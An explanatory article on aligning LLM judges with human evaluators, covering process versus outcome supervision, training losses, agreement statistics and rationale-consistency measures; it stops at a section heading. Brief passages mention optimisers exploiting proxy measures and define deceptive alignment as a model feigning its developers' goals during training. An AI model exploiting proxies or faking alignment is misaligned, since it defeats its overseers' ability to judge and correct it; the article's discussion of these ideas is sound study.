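# Aligning LLM judges to human evaluators: supervising the reasoning and supervising the verdict

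## What an LLM judge is and what it can learn from a human evaluator

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues) that scores, ranks or classifies other texts in place of a human evaluator. Researchers turned to LLM judges because older methods of evaluation have opposite faults. Expert readers are thorough, but slow, expensive and not always consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a bad guide to the quality of a story. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLM judge as an attempt to combine the experts' attention to context with the low cost of the metrics.

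An LLM judge succeeds only to the extent that its evaluations match those of the people it replaces. A model with only general training may match them poorly, in which case it needs further training on human evaluations. Methods for this training differ mostly in whether the data includes only the evaluator's grade or also some of the reasoning behind it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Gu and colleagues write the basic operation as

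$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text under evaluation, $C$ is the surrounding context, $\oplus$ joins the two into one prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model generates. The context usually holds the task that the text responds to, such as an essay question or a user's request, and a rubric, meaning the written criteria and scale that an evaluator applies (another name for it is a codebook). For some tasks it also holds a model answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, judges grade a single student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, so missing steps and partial credit matter a good deal.

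The evaluation consists of a verdict, which is the final score, label or preference, and sometimes a reasoning trace before it, the step-by-step text in which the judge works towards the verdict. A typical prompt, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for step-by-step reasoning and then for a whole number from 1 to 10. A language model produces text from left to right, so written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then it may not, since each written step is itself the output of an opaque process. Some judges write no trace. For example, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a project on grading critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments, takes the rating straight from the probabilities that the model gives to the digits 0 to 9.

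A scoring judge grades one text at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two texts and sometimes may declare a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models and people agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. But a comparison doesn't show how good either text is, since a bad essay can still be picked over another bad one. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of texts, and eight texts that need only eight scores form 28 pairs.

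That arithmetic matters most when the judge supplies the reward for training another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly used scoring for this reason in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their judges graded every response that the model in training produced, and hosting the judges that wrote reasoning took as many machines as the training itself. A judge that writes reasons and supplies the reward is called a generative reward model. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that developers need such models because a computer can check a mathematics answer or run a program but can't test creative writing in a comparable way.

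Judges also grade models on benchmarks of open-ended requests and filter data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, for example, used judge models to screen machine-written critiques before adding them to its dataset. A systematic error in a judge causes some models to be misranked on a benchmark, and when the judge is used to train another model, that model can learn the error.

### Four signals from one graded essay

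A rationale is the set of reasons a person or an LLM judge states for a verdict. Suppose a teacher gives an essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars 2 out of 5 for argument. The teacher's rationale might be that the essay states its position only in the last paragraph, doesn't support its claim that shops would gain trade, and never considers disabled residents who depend on a car.

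An untrained judge evaluates the same essay four times, with some randomness in its wording. Two traces end in the teacher's grade of 2, one in a 3 and one in a 4. One of the traces that end in a 2 cites the missing evidence about trade, while the other marks the essay down for being short, which did not bother the teacher.

A developer can make four kinds of training record from this material. All four have the same input (the essay question, essay and rubric) but differ in the text that the judge learns to produce.

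| Signal | What the teacher supplies | Text the judge learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Copied steps | Three reasons and the grade | "The essay states its position only at the end. Nothing supports the claim that shops would gain trade. It never considers disabled residents. Grade: 2." |
| Selected steps | The grade, as a filter on traces that the judge wrote | "The writing is lively, but the claim about trade rests on no figures or examples. Grade: 2." |
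| Improved steps | A new grade, and a new sentence in place of "The examples support the claims well" | "The writing is lively. Nothing supports the claim about trade. Grade: 2." |
| Verdict alone | The grade | "Grade: 2." |

The reasoning steps a judge learns to copy don't have to come from a human evaluator. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, smaller judges learned to reproduce the reasoning and scores of a larger model. A human evaluator can also improve a judge's steps by correcting its instructions instead of its reasoning trace, for example by adding to the rubric that a claim without evidence limits the grade to at most 2.

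The verdict alone is an outcome signal because it shows only whether, or how closely, the judge's verdict matches the human one. Copied and improved steps are process signals because they carry information about how to reach the verdict. Selected steps can be either. If the teacher supplies only a verdict to filter traces by, the signal is about the outcome, even though the record contains a full trace. The trace that criticizes length then passes the filter as easily as the good one. If the teacher reads both traces and rejects the one about length, the selection also carries information about process.

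Researchers differ on how often the richer records are available. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) reports that evaluators' reasoning is largely absent from existing datasets because writing it down takes much longer than giving a label. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that many human preference datasets do contain reasons, which training on verdicts ignores. The two papers probably differ partly because they describe records of different lengths. The reasons that Hong and colleagues train on are one or two sentences long, much shorter than a full reasoning trace.

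### Two ways of training on them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given example outputs. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts it so that the tokens of the example become more probable. For an input $x$ and a target text $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

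where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. All four records in the table fit this formula. With the verdict alone, the sum covers little more than the grade. With copied steps it covers several dozen tokens of reasons and then the grade, so most of the pressure falls on the wording of the reasons.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model samples several outputs for the same input, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so. For a pairwise judge the usual reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 if not. For scores, Liu and colleagues use a reward that falls with the square of the error,

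$$r = \frac{M - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{M}$$

with $\hat{s}$ the judge's score, $s$ the target score and $M$ the largest squared error the scale permits, which is 16 on a scale from 1 to 5. An output without a valid score gets −1. The four traces about the essay, with verdicts 2, 2, 3 and 4, therefore earn 1, 1, 0.94 and 0.75. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

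$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. The result, called the advantage, is about +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68 for the four outputs. Training applies each advantage equally to every token of its trace, so the trace containing the complaint about length is reinforced exactly as much as the trace containing the point about missing evidence. Full versions of the algorithm also limit how much a single update can change the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to these methods.

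### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between process and outcome predates its use with LLM judges. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, set it out in the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and credited most of the thinking to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They described a spectrum from systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly to systems trained only on their final results. They expected most real systems to fall in between, and gave three examples. A search engine might score documents on separate questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and use readers' ratings only to set the weights of those scores. A question-answering system might follow human-designed stages but learn its search queries from how well people rate the final answers. A business adviser might imitate decisions that look good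 to a supervisor beforehand, and use predicted returns to choose among those that look about equally good.

They worried about supervising outcomes because any measurable result is a proxy. It cannot fully separate things seeming good from things being good, and a strong enough optimiser will exploit the difference.

The early experiments supervised the reasoning of models that solve mathematics problems, rather than that of judges. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model to imitate human solutions to school word problems. They trained another on those of its own solutions that ended in the right number, an early form of training on selected steps. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for selection. But among solutions with a right answer, 11.4%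 of those from the model trained by imitation contained a faulty step, against 19.8% from the model trained by selection. In one such faulty solution, the model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) moved to harder problems and paid people for 800,000 labels on individual steps. They trained reward models to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final-answer labels. The two training sets were not directly comparable, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment on identical data. OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), left open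 how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

### A person's judgment in place of an answer key

There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to judges unchanged. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so checking the answer indirectly checks the steps. A pairwise judge, by contrast, has only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right half the time. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to produce more different results in other domains.

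Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a judge's critique is flawed when its verdict matches the human preference. This was the case for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while on mathematics problems correct answers very rarely had invalid reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because a critique counted as flawed if it was too unlike a human annotator's, and a judge can find a real fault that the annotator left out.

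The deeper difference is that the target is somebody's judgment. Hong and colleagues split a judge's work into choosing the criteria and applying them rigorously. On a coding task the criterion is plain, so the verdict depends on how rigorously the judge applies it, but on a request for advice the choice and weighting of criteria can decide the verdict.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across thousands of comparisons. In one case, 19 LLM judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans because they disagreed about which qualities mattered more. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful. Seven human raters did much the same on 21 hand-picked cases, agreeing on 93% of the individual qualities but only 58% of the overall choices. Judges can also disagree about the qualities themselves. When LLM judges chose different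 winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time. Still, the pattern suggests what a rationale can add to a grade. This teacher's three reasons nearly make explicit a preference for evidence over lively prose, which a bare 2 does not show.

### Agreeing with the evaluator and being right

When the target is a person's judgment, a judge can match it and still be wrong. Suppose the essay did cite a survey of shopkeepers, in a footnote that the teacher overlooked. A judge that notices the footnote and gives a 3 is more accurate than the teacher but less aligned with the teacher, and training on any of the four records would push it back towards the teacher's mistake. If the record includes the teacher's reasons, a second reader can find the mistake by checking "nothing supports the claim" against the essay, whereas a score of 2 alone gives that reader no specific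 claim to check.

Many rationales mix verifiable claims with preferences. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert who compared two sets of advertisements and listed four reasons for choosing one. One reason was that the losing set broke a 100-character limit, which can be checked by counting. Another was that hashtags do not belong in advertisements, which is a matter of taste. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the expert's winner, but o3 gave three of the four reasons and o3-mini gave none. The paper's measure of rationale consistency, the share of the human's reasons that the judge also gives, captures this difference, while the verdict does not. o3-mini had credited the winning set for a statement that it kept to the limit, without checking the length.

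Different groups of people can judge the same text differently, so an LLM judge may agree with one group and not another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's correlation with the experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality being rated. Its correlation with the crowdworkers was between 0.03 and 0.07, where 0 means no relation. Larger models agreed better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

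Carelessness among the crowdworkers probably does not explain the difference, because their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.62. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, so the two groups seem to have rated different things. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also saw each other's scores before a second round, and the data cannot separate the effect of this procedure from that of expertise. The study does not show that either panel was right. A developer who trains a judge on one panel's ratings is therefore choosing whose standard the judge will follow, and a reported agreement figure means little unless the report identifies the panel.

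## Measuring agreement on verdicts and on reasons

An agreement figure also depends on which statistic is used, because the common statistics measure different kinds of agreement. Suppose the teacher and two judges each grade the same eight essays from 1 to 5.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
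| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Judge A ranks the essays in the same order as the teacher but scores each one a point too high. Judge B's average score matches the teacher's, but four of its eight scores are off by a point.

| Measure | What it captures | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of identical scores | 0% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores, corrected for chance | −0.23 | 0.33 |
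| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The same, with small misses costing less | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | Agreement on order | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in scores that comes from the essays | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mean squared error | Average squared gap (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of identical scores and $P_e$ is the share that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. Judge B and the teacher both give the grades 1 to 4 a quarter of the time each, so $P_e$ is 0.25 and kappa is (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Plain kappa treats a 2 in place of a 3 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. For ordered scores, researchers therefore often weight each miss by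 its square, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does.

Kendall's tau depends only on how the essays are ordered. The eight essays form 28 pairs, and the teacher and the two judges each tie four. In the version of tau that allows for ties, tau here is the number of pairs a judge puts in the teacher's order, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by 24. Judge A puts 24 pairs in the teacher's order and none in the opposite order, so its tau is 1. Judge B puts 18 in the teacher's order and 2 in the opposite order, so its tau is about 0.67.

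The intraclass correlation has several versions. The one in the table is an estimate of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the three variances come from real differences between essays, from one grader being more generous than another, and from everything else. Judge A loses points only through the middle term.

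Judge B does better on every measure except tau. But subtracting 1 from all of Judge A's scores would make it a perfect judge, while no such shift improves Judge B. Judge A is poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores are at the wrong level, and calibration is usually easier to fix than order. Even without the fix, Judge A is better for picking the best of several essays. If the pass mark is 3, however, Judge A passes six essays where the teacher passes four, while Judge B passes the same four as the teacher. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa on the pass/fail decision alongside correlation and average error.

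### What chance agreement does to the figures

A judge's accuracy can be much higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a gap of at least 30 points on MT-Bench for each of the ten newest judges it tested. Gemini's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 69%, which requires one label to be far more common than the others. The paper therefore can't be right to attribute the size of the gap to an even balance between "A wins", "B wins" and "tie". Three equally common labels would give a chance agreement of one third, and 84.9% accuracy would then mean a kappa of about 0.77.

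Labels in safety evaluation are usually skewed because most replies are harmless. Kappa can then be low even when judges usually match, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside it. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 5 replies out of 100 as unsafe, but only one reply is on both lists. They agree on 92 replies, and kappa is 0.16. I think the low kappa reflects a real problem here, since the judge missed four of the five replies the person marked unsafe.

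### Human disagreement as a limit

People who grade the same text often disagree, and this limits how well any judge can score. Suppose several teachers grade essays as pass or fail, and each matches the group's consensus on 90% of essays, with errors that are independent of the other teachers' errors. Any two of them then agree on 82% of essays. A judge that always gives the consensus verdict has a measured accuracy of 90% against any one teacher, even though it makes no mistakes.

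The example also shows how a judge can agree with people more than people agree with one another. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, found this for a few of the 54 models they tested. Three experts and each model scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The researchers called 23 models "human-like" and four "super-consistent", and left open whether the four were more reliable or were oversimplifying. The labels are fragile, because the cut-off depends on the spread among three pairs of experts. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like even though its kappa of 0.806 is higher than the 0.804 of bagel-34b, which counts as super-consistent.

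Agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three LLM judges graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Weighted kappa averaged 0.47 among the humans and 0.71 among the models. Nearly all of the difference came from three answers on a point that the regulations do not settle. The models may have agreed on those three because they share a grading habit, so their agreement doesn't show that the examiners were wrong.

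### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing a judge with the human level of agreement does not settle how close the judge must come. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

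1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each text, measure how closely the left-out annotator's verdict matches the verdicts of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the model's verdict. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same label. For scores, it is the root of the average squared difference, with smaller being closer.
3. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
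4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$ by more than chance would explain, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 essays the model does at least as well as one expert teacher on 75 and the teacher does at least as well as the model on 70, with ties on 45. The test compares 0.75 with 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.50, so the model passes easily. Given enough essays, a model with 0.65 against the teacher's 0.75 would also pass, because 0.65 is above 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. How much worse is acceptable depends on what the work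 costs and how serious a mistake would be, which a statistical test cannot determine.

The results show why a fixed accuracy threshold would be misleading. GPT-4o passed the test on a task about how two words are related, where it matched the majority label on only 38% of items, but failed on MT-Bench, where it matched 68%. The word task had 16 categories, and its annotators agreed with one another only 33% of the time, so 38% was respectable. MT-Bench's annotators agreed 66% of the time, although the dataset was also small, which gave the test less evidence. Across ten datasets and six models, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method.

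To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho^f$ over the annotators. They prove that a judge gets the maximum of 1 if it gives each item the annotators' majority label or mean score. However, on SummEval, where experts rate news summaries, Mistral had the highest average of the six models even though its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.12). GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but a lower average. The paper attributes this partly to unbalanced labels. When most summaries get similar scores, a judge can give scores close to the experts' without distinguishing good summaries from bad.

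The original test also requires the same annotators to label every text, which they don't do in many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the model's, and measures agreement before and after the swap with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it has to stay above 0.56 after the swap.

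The evaluation covered 201 pairings of 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, with 20 datasets. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 35.3% of the pairings passed, and 47.3% passed when each model used whichever prompt suited it best. Results varied mostly by task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha was 0.90 among people and at most 0.61 after the swap. One image dataset had known correct answers, so test results could be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

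Human disagreement affects the two tests in opposite ways. In the original, heavy disagreement makes each comparison noisy, so a model rarely wins. In the newer test, disagreement widens the margin, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. They also simulated a pool of two groups with different standards. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did, so a model can pass on a mixed panel even if it agrees poorly with some of its members.

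### The same ranking, different behaviour

Debate speeches provide a real case of a judge that ranks well but scores at the wrong level. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 631 speeches, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 as an opening speech. They took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and recalculated weighted kappa. Several models matched the agreement of the people they replaced, and Qwen-72B exceeded it.

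The stronger models still gave systematically lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, much as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. Adding or subtracting a constant would correct Judge A's scores but not Qwen-72B's, because the difference between Qwen-72B's scores and people's depends on who or what wrote the speech. A developer who used Qwen-72B to compare machine-written speeches with human ones would rank them in the right order but greatly overstate the difference in quality.

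One explanation in the paper for the gap is that averaging over 15 people smooths out extreme ratings. Averaging doesn't change the mean, so it can't create the gap, though it may hide individual raters who were just as harsh. The choice of statistic also changed which model looked better. Llama-3.1-8B beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on kappa, which depends on how often a judge uses each score, but lost to it on tau.

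Agreement on these speeches may not carry over to new ones, either. The five judges the researchers picked for the final comparison rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether human raters would agree.

### Comparing reasons

None of these statistics shows why a judge and a person disagree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that correlation, kappa and alpha gave broadly similar results and little insight into where judges and people diverged. Rationale consistency, the measure from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by Wang and colleagues, directly compares the judge's reasons with the person's.

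The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses to a request and explain their preference. The researchers took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English. GPT-5 then split the experts' free-form comments into atomic reasons, each making a single specific point. The researchers told it to keep only faults that the comments supported with evidence, merge duplicates, and drop vague praise and contradictory remarks. They kept comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37. They read 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the experts' comments.

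The judge under test is given the same request and responses, lists its reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. Every judge lists the same number of reasons, for example five, because otherwise a judge could raise its score by listing every reason it can generate.

A meta-judge, which is another language model, then compares the two lists. It gives each human reason $i$ and judge reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A full match requires the same point with the same key evidence, while "this one is illogical", with no indication of where, gets 0. Each reason can belong to only one match, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't count for three human reasons at once. The total for one comparison is the best one-to-one matching $\pi$,

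$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

and rationale consistency averages the recovered share over $N$ comparisons:

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

Here $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$. For the comparison of the two sets of advertisements, which B won, the matching is as follows.

| Expert's reason | o3 | o3-mini |
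|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | Matched | No match |
| A uses hashtags | No match | No match |
| A goes over 100 characters | Matched, with lengths of 110 to 120 | No match: credits B for mentioning the limit |
| B leaves out playing "in advance" | Matched | No match |
| Rationale consistency | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/4 = 0 |

The last of the four reasons is a fault in B, the winning set. Like the expert, o3 identified that fault but still preferred B because A had worse ones. o3-mini's other reasons included B's emoji and clear labels.

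### What 19 models scored

Wang and colleagues ran 19 models through this procedure. Verdict accuracy was mostly between 76% and 82%, while rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to just under 0.4. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their accuracy was similar. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro at similar accuracy.

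The paper calls a right verdict for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The experiment doesn't test for pretence, and o3-mini's reasons about emoji look more like carelessness.

When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen-Plus as the meta-judge, the models' scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly). This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one meta-judge. Both meta-judges could still make the same errors, and finding those would require comparing their matches with matches that people made.

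For the second check, different annotators compared pieces of creative writing. The researchers started with 350 comparisons and kept the 207 on which the annotators did not disagree. The rankings of nine models on the two benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The rankings differed mostly near the top. GPT-5 came first on HelpSteer3 and third in creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. GPT-5 had also written the HelpSteer3 lists, while Gemini 3 Flash tidied the creative-writing ones. That may have helped GPT-5 a little on HelpSteer3, though the change of subject could explain its drop equally well.

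It is harder to say whether 0.4 is low. The paper treats it as a sign that judges need to improve a lot, but doesn't report how many of the reasons a second person would recover. Human disagreement limits how closely judges can match human verdicts. It should also limit how closely they can match human reasons, probably more strongly, because people who agree on a winner can notice different faults.

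In one of the paper's examples, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, and three evaluators compare two replies. The final list combines their comments into three reasons. The third evaluator's printed comment contains only one of them, that the first reply gives no source for its claim that Geoffrey Howe felt "mesmerized". If this evaluator were scored the way an LLM judge is, the score would be 0.33.

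### Good reasons that earn nothing

Rationale consistency measures how many of the human's reasons the judge finds, not how many of the judge's own reasons are good, so a valid point that the human missed adds nothing to the score. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user asked for a list of fighting moves for a character called Valencia Inferno. A judge correctly noticed that the second response wrote "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia". Neither typo was on the human list, so the judge got credit only for the one listed fault it found and scored 0.33.

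Sometimes an evaluator did make the point, but preparing the list removed it. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 as a judge objected that the first reply had switched to Geoffrey Howe when the user probably meant Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. An evaluator had commented that the man's first name was really Douglas, but the splitting step discarded this remark as extraneous, so the judge got no credit for its objection.

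A human evaluator's reason can also depend on one reading of an ambiguous request. The user who wanted advertisements wrote only "count limit 100", which the expert and o3 both took to mean characters. If it meant words, the four advertisements in set A would meet the limit even combined, at about 65 words. A judge that read the request this way would lose a quarter of the available score for a defensible interpretation.

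Rationale consistency also doesn't penalize false reasons, except that they use up places on the list. A judge that finds all four human reasons and invents a fifth scores 1, the same as a judge whose fifth reason is a real fault that the annotators overlooked. This may matter little for ranking models if they all lose credit at similar rates. It matters more when developers use rationale consistency as a training reward, because the judge then learns to prefer the faults that annotators tend to write down over others that are just as real. To separate overlooked faults from invented ones, someone would have to check the judge's unmatched reasons against the text.

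## Training on final verdicts

Although some datasets include human reasons, Wang and colleagues note that generative reward models learn mainly from verdicts. A judge can learn to predict the human's label, to spread its probability over that label and nearby ones, or to score one text above another. It can also generate reasoning freely and receive a reward when its verdict matches the human's.

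### Predicting the label

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the grade alone. For a text that a person graded $s$, its loss reduces to

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the judge gives to that grade. The formula ignores the order of the grades. If the teacher gives a 2, a judge that puts its remaining probability on 5 pays no more than one that puts it on 3.

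One remedy uses the judge's average score, $\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$, which weights each possible grade by its probability. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the label loss for text-only essays and adds a penalty for the distance between this average and the human score.

The average is useful after training too. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that ratings change from one sample to the next, cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. Averages break many of these ties. For example, 4 may be the most likely grade for two essays, but the judge may give the first a 40% chance of a 5 and the second a 10% chance. If the remaining probability is on 4, their averages are 4.4 and 4.1.

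On its own, however, the average is a poor training target, because very different beliefs can produce the same number.

### Spreading probability around a human score

A judge can instead learn to match a bell curve centred on the human score. For a curve of width $w$, the target probability of grade $k$ and the loss are

$$q(k) = \frac{e^{-(k-s)^2/2w^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(j-s)^2/2w^2}}, \qquad L_{\text{spread}} = -\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$$

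Suppose the teacher gives an essay a 2, the width is one grade, and three judges assign these probabilities:

| | Probability of grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Label loss | Error of the average score | Spread loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 0.25, 0.40, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| Judge D | 0.05, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| Judge E | 0.73, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.23 | 4.61 | 0 | 3.31 |

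Judge C is roughly right. Judge D concentrates its probability on grades 2 and 5, but its label loss is the same as Judge C's. Judge E gives the correct grade almost no probability, yet its average grade is exactly 2. Only the spread loss ranks the three sensibly. The lowest possible spread loss here is 1.25, and Judge C is already close to it.

The bell curve assumes the same uncertainty about every text. Where several people have graded a text, a developer can use their actual disagreement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to match the share of annotators who chose each label. If five teachers grade an essay 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the target is 60% on 2 and 20% each on 3 and 4, whereas ordinary training would keep only the 2. Their loss is

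$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{q}_\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{q}_\theta, \mathbf{r})$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ holds the annotators' shares, $\mathbf{q}_\theta$ the judge's probabilities and $\mathbf{r}$ the most frequent label. The KL divergence measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the annotators' shares. The cross-entropy term CE is the label loss from above, which the researchers kept to stabilise training, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

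Five annotators give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the small change to the share of annotators choosing each label that would increase the judge's error most, and train on the altered shares. The full method beat training on the most frequent label across tasks that included rating summaries and comparing chatbot replies. But the method needs several labels per text, and some comparisons in their chatbot data had only one reviewer, so there was no disagreement to learn from.

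When only the average human score is available, a developer can divide the probability between the two nearest grades. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) does this in its evaluation, where a human score of 3.7 becomes 30% on 3 and 70% on 4. This split looks like mild disagreement even if the raters gave a mixture of 1s and 5s.

### A judge of philosophical arguments

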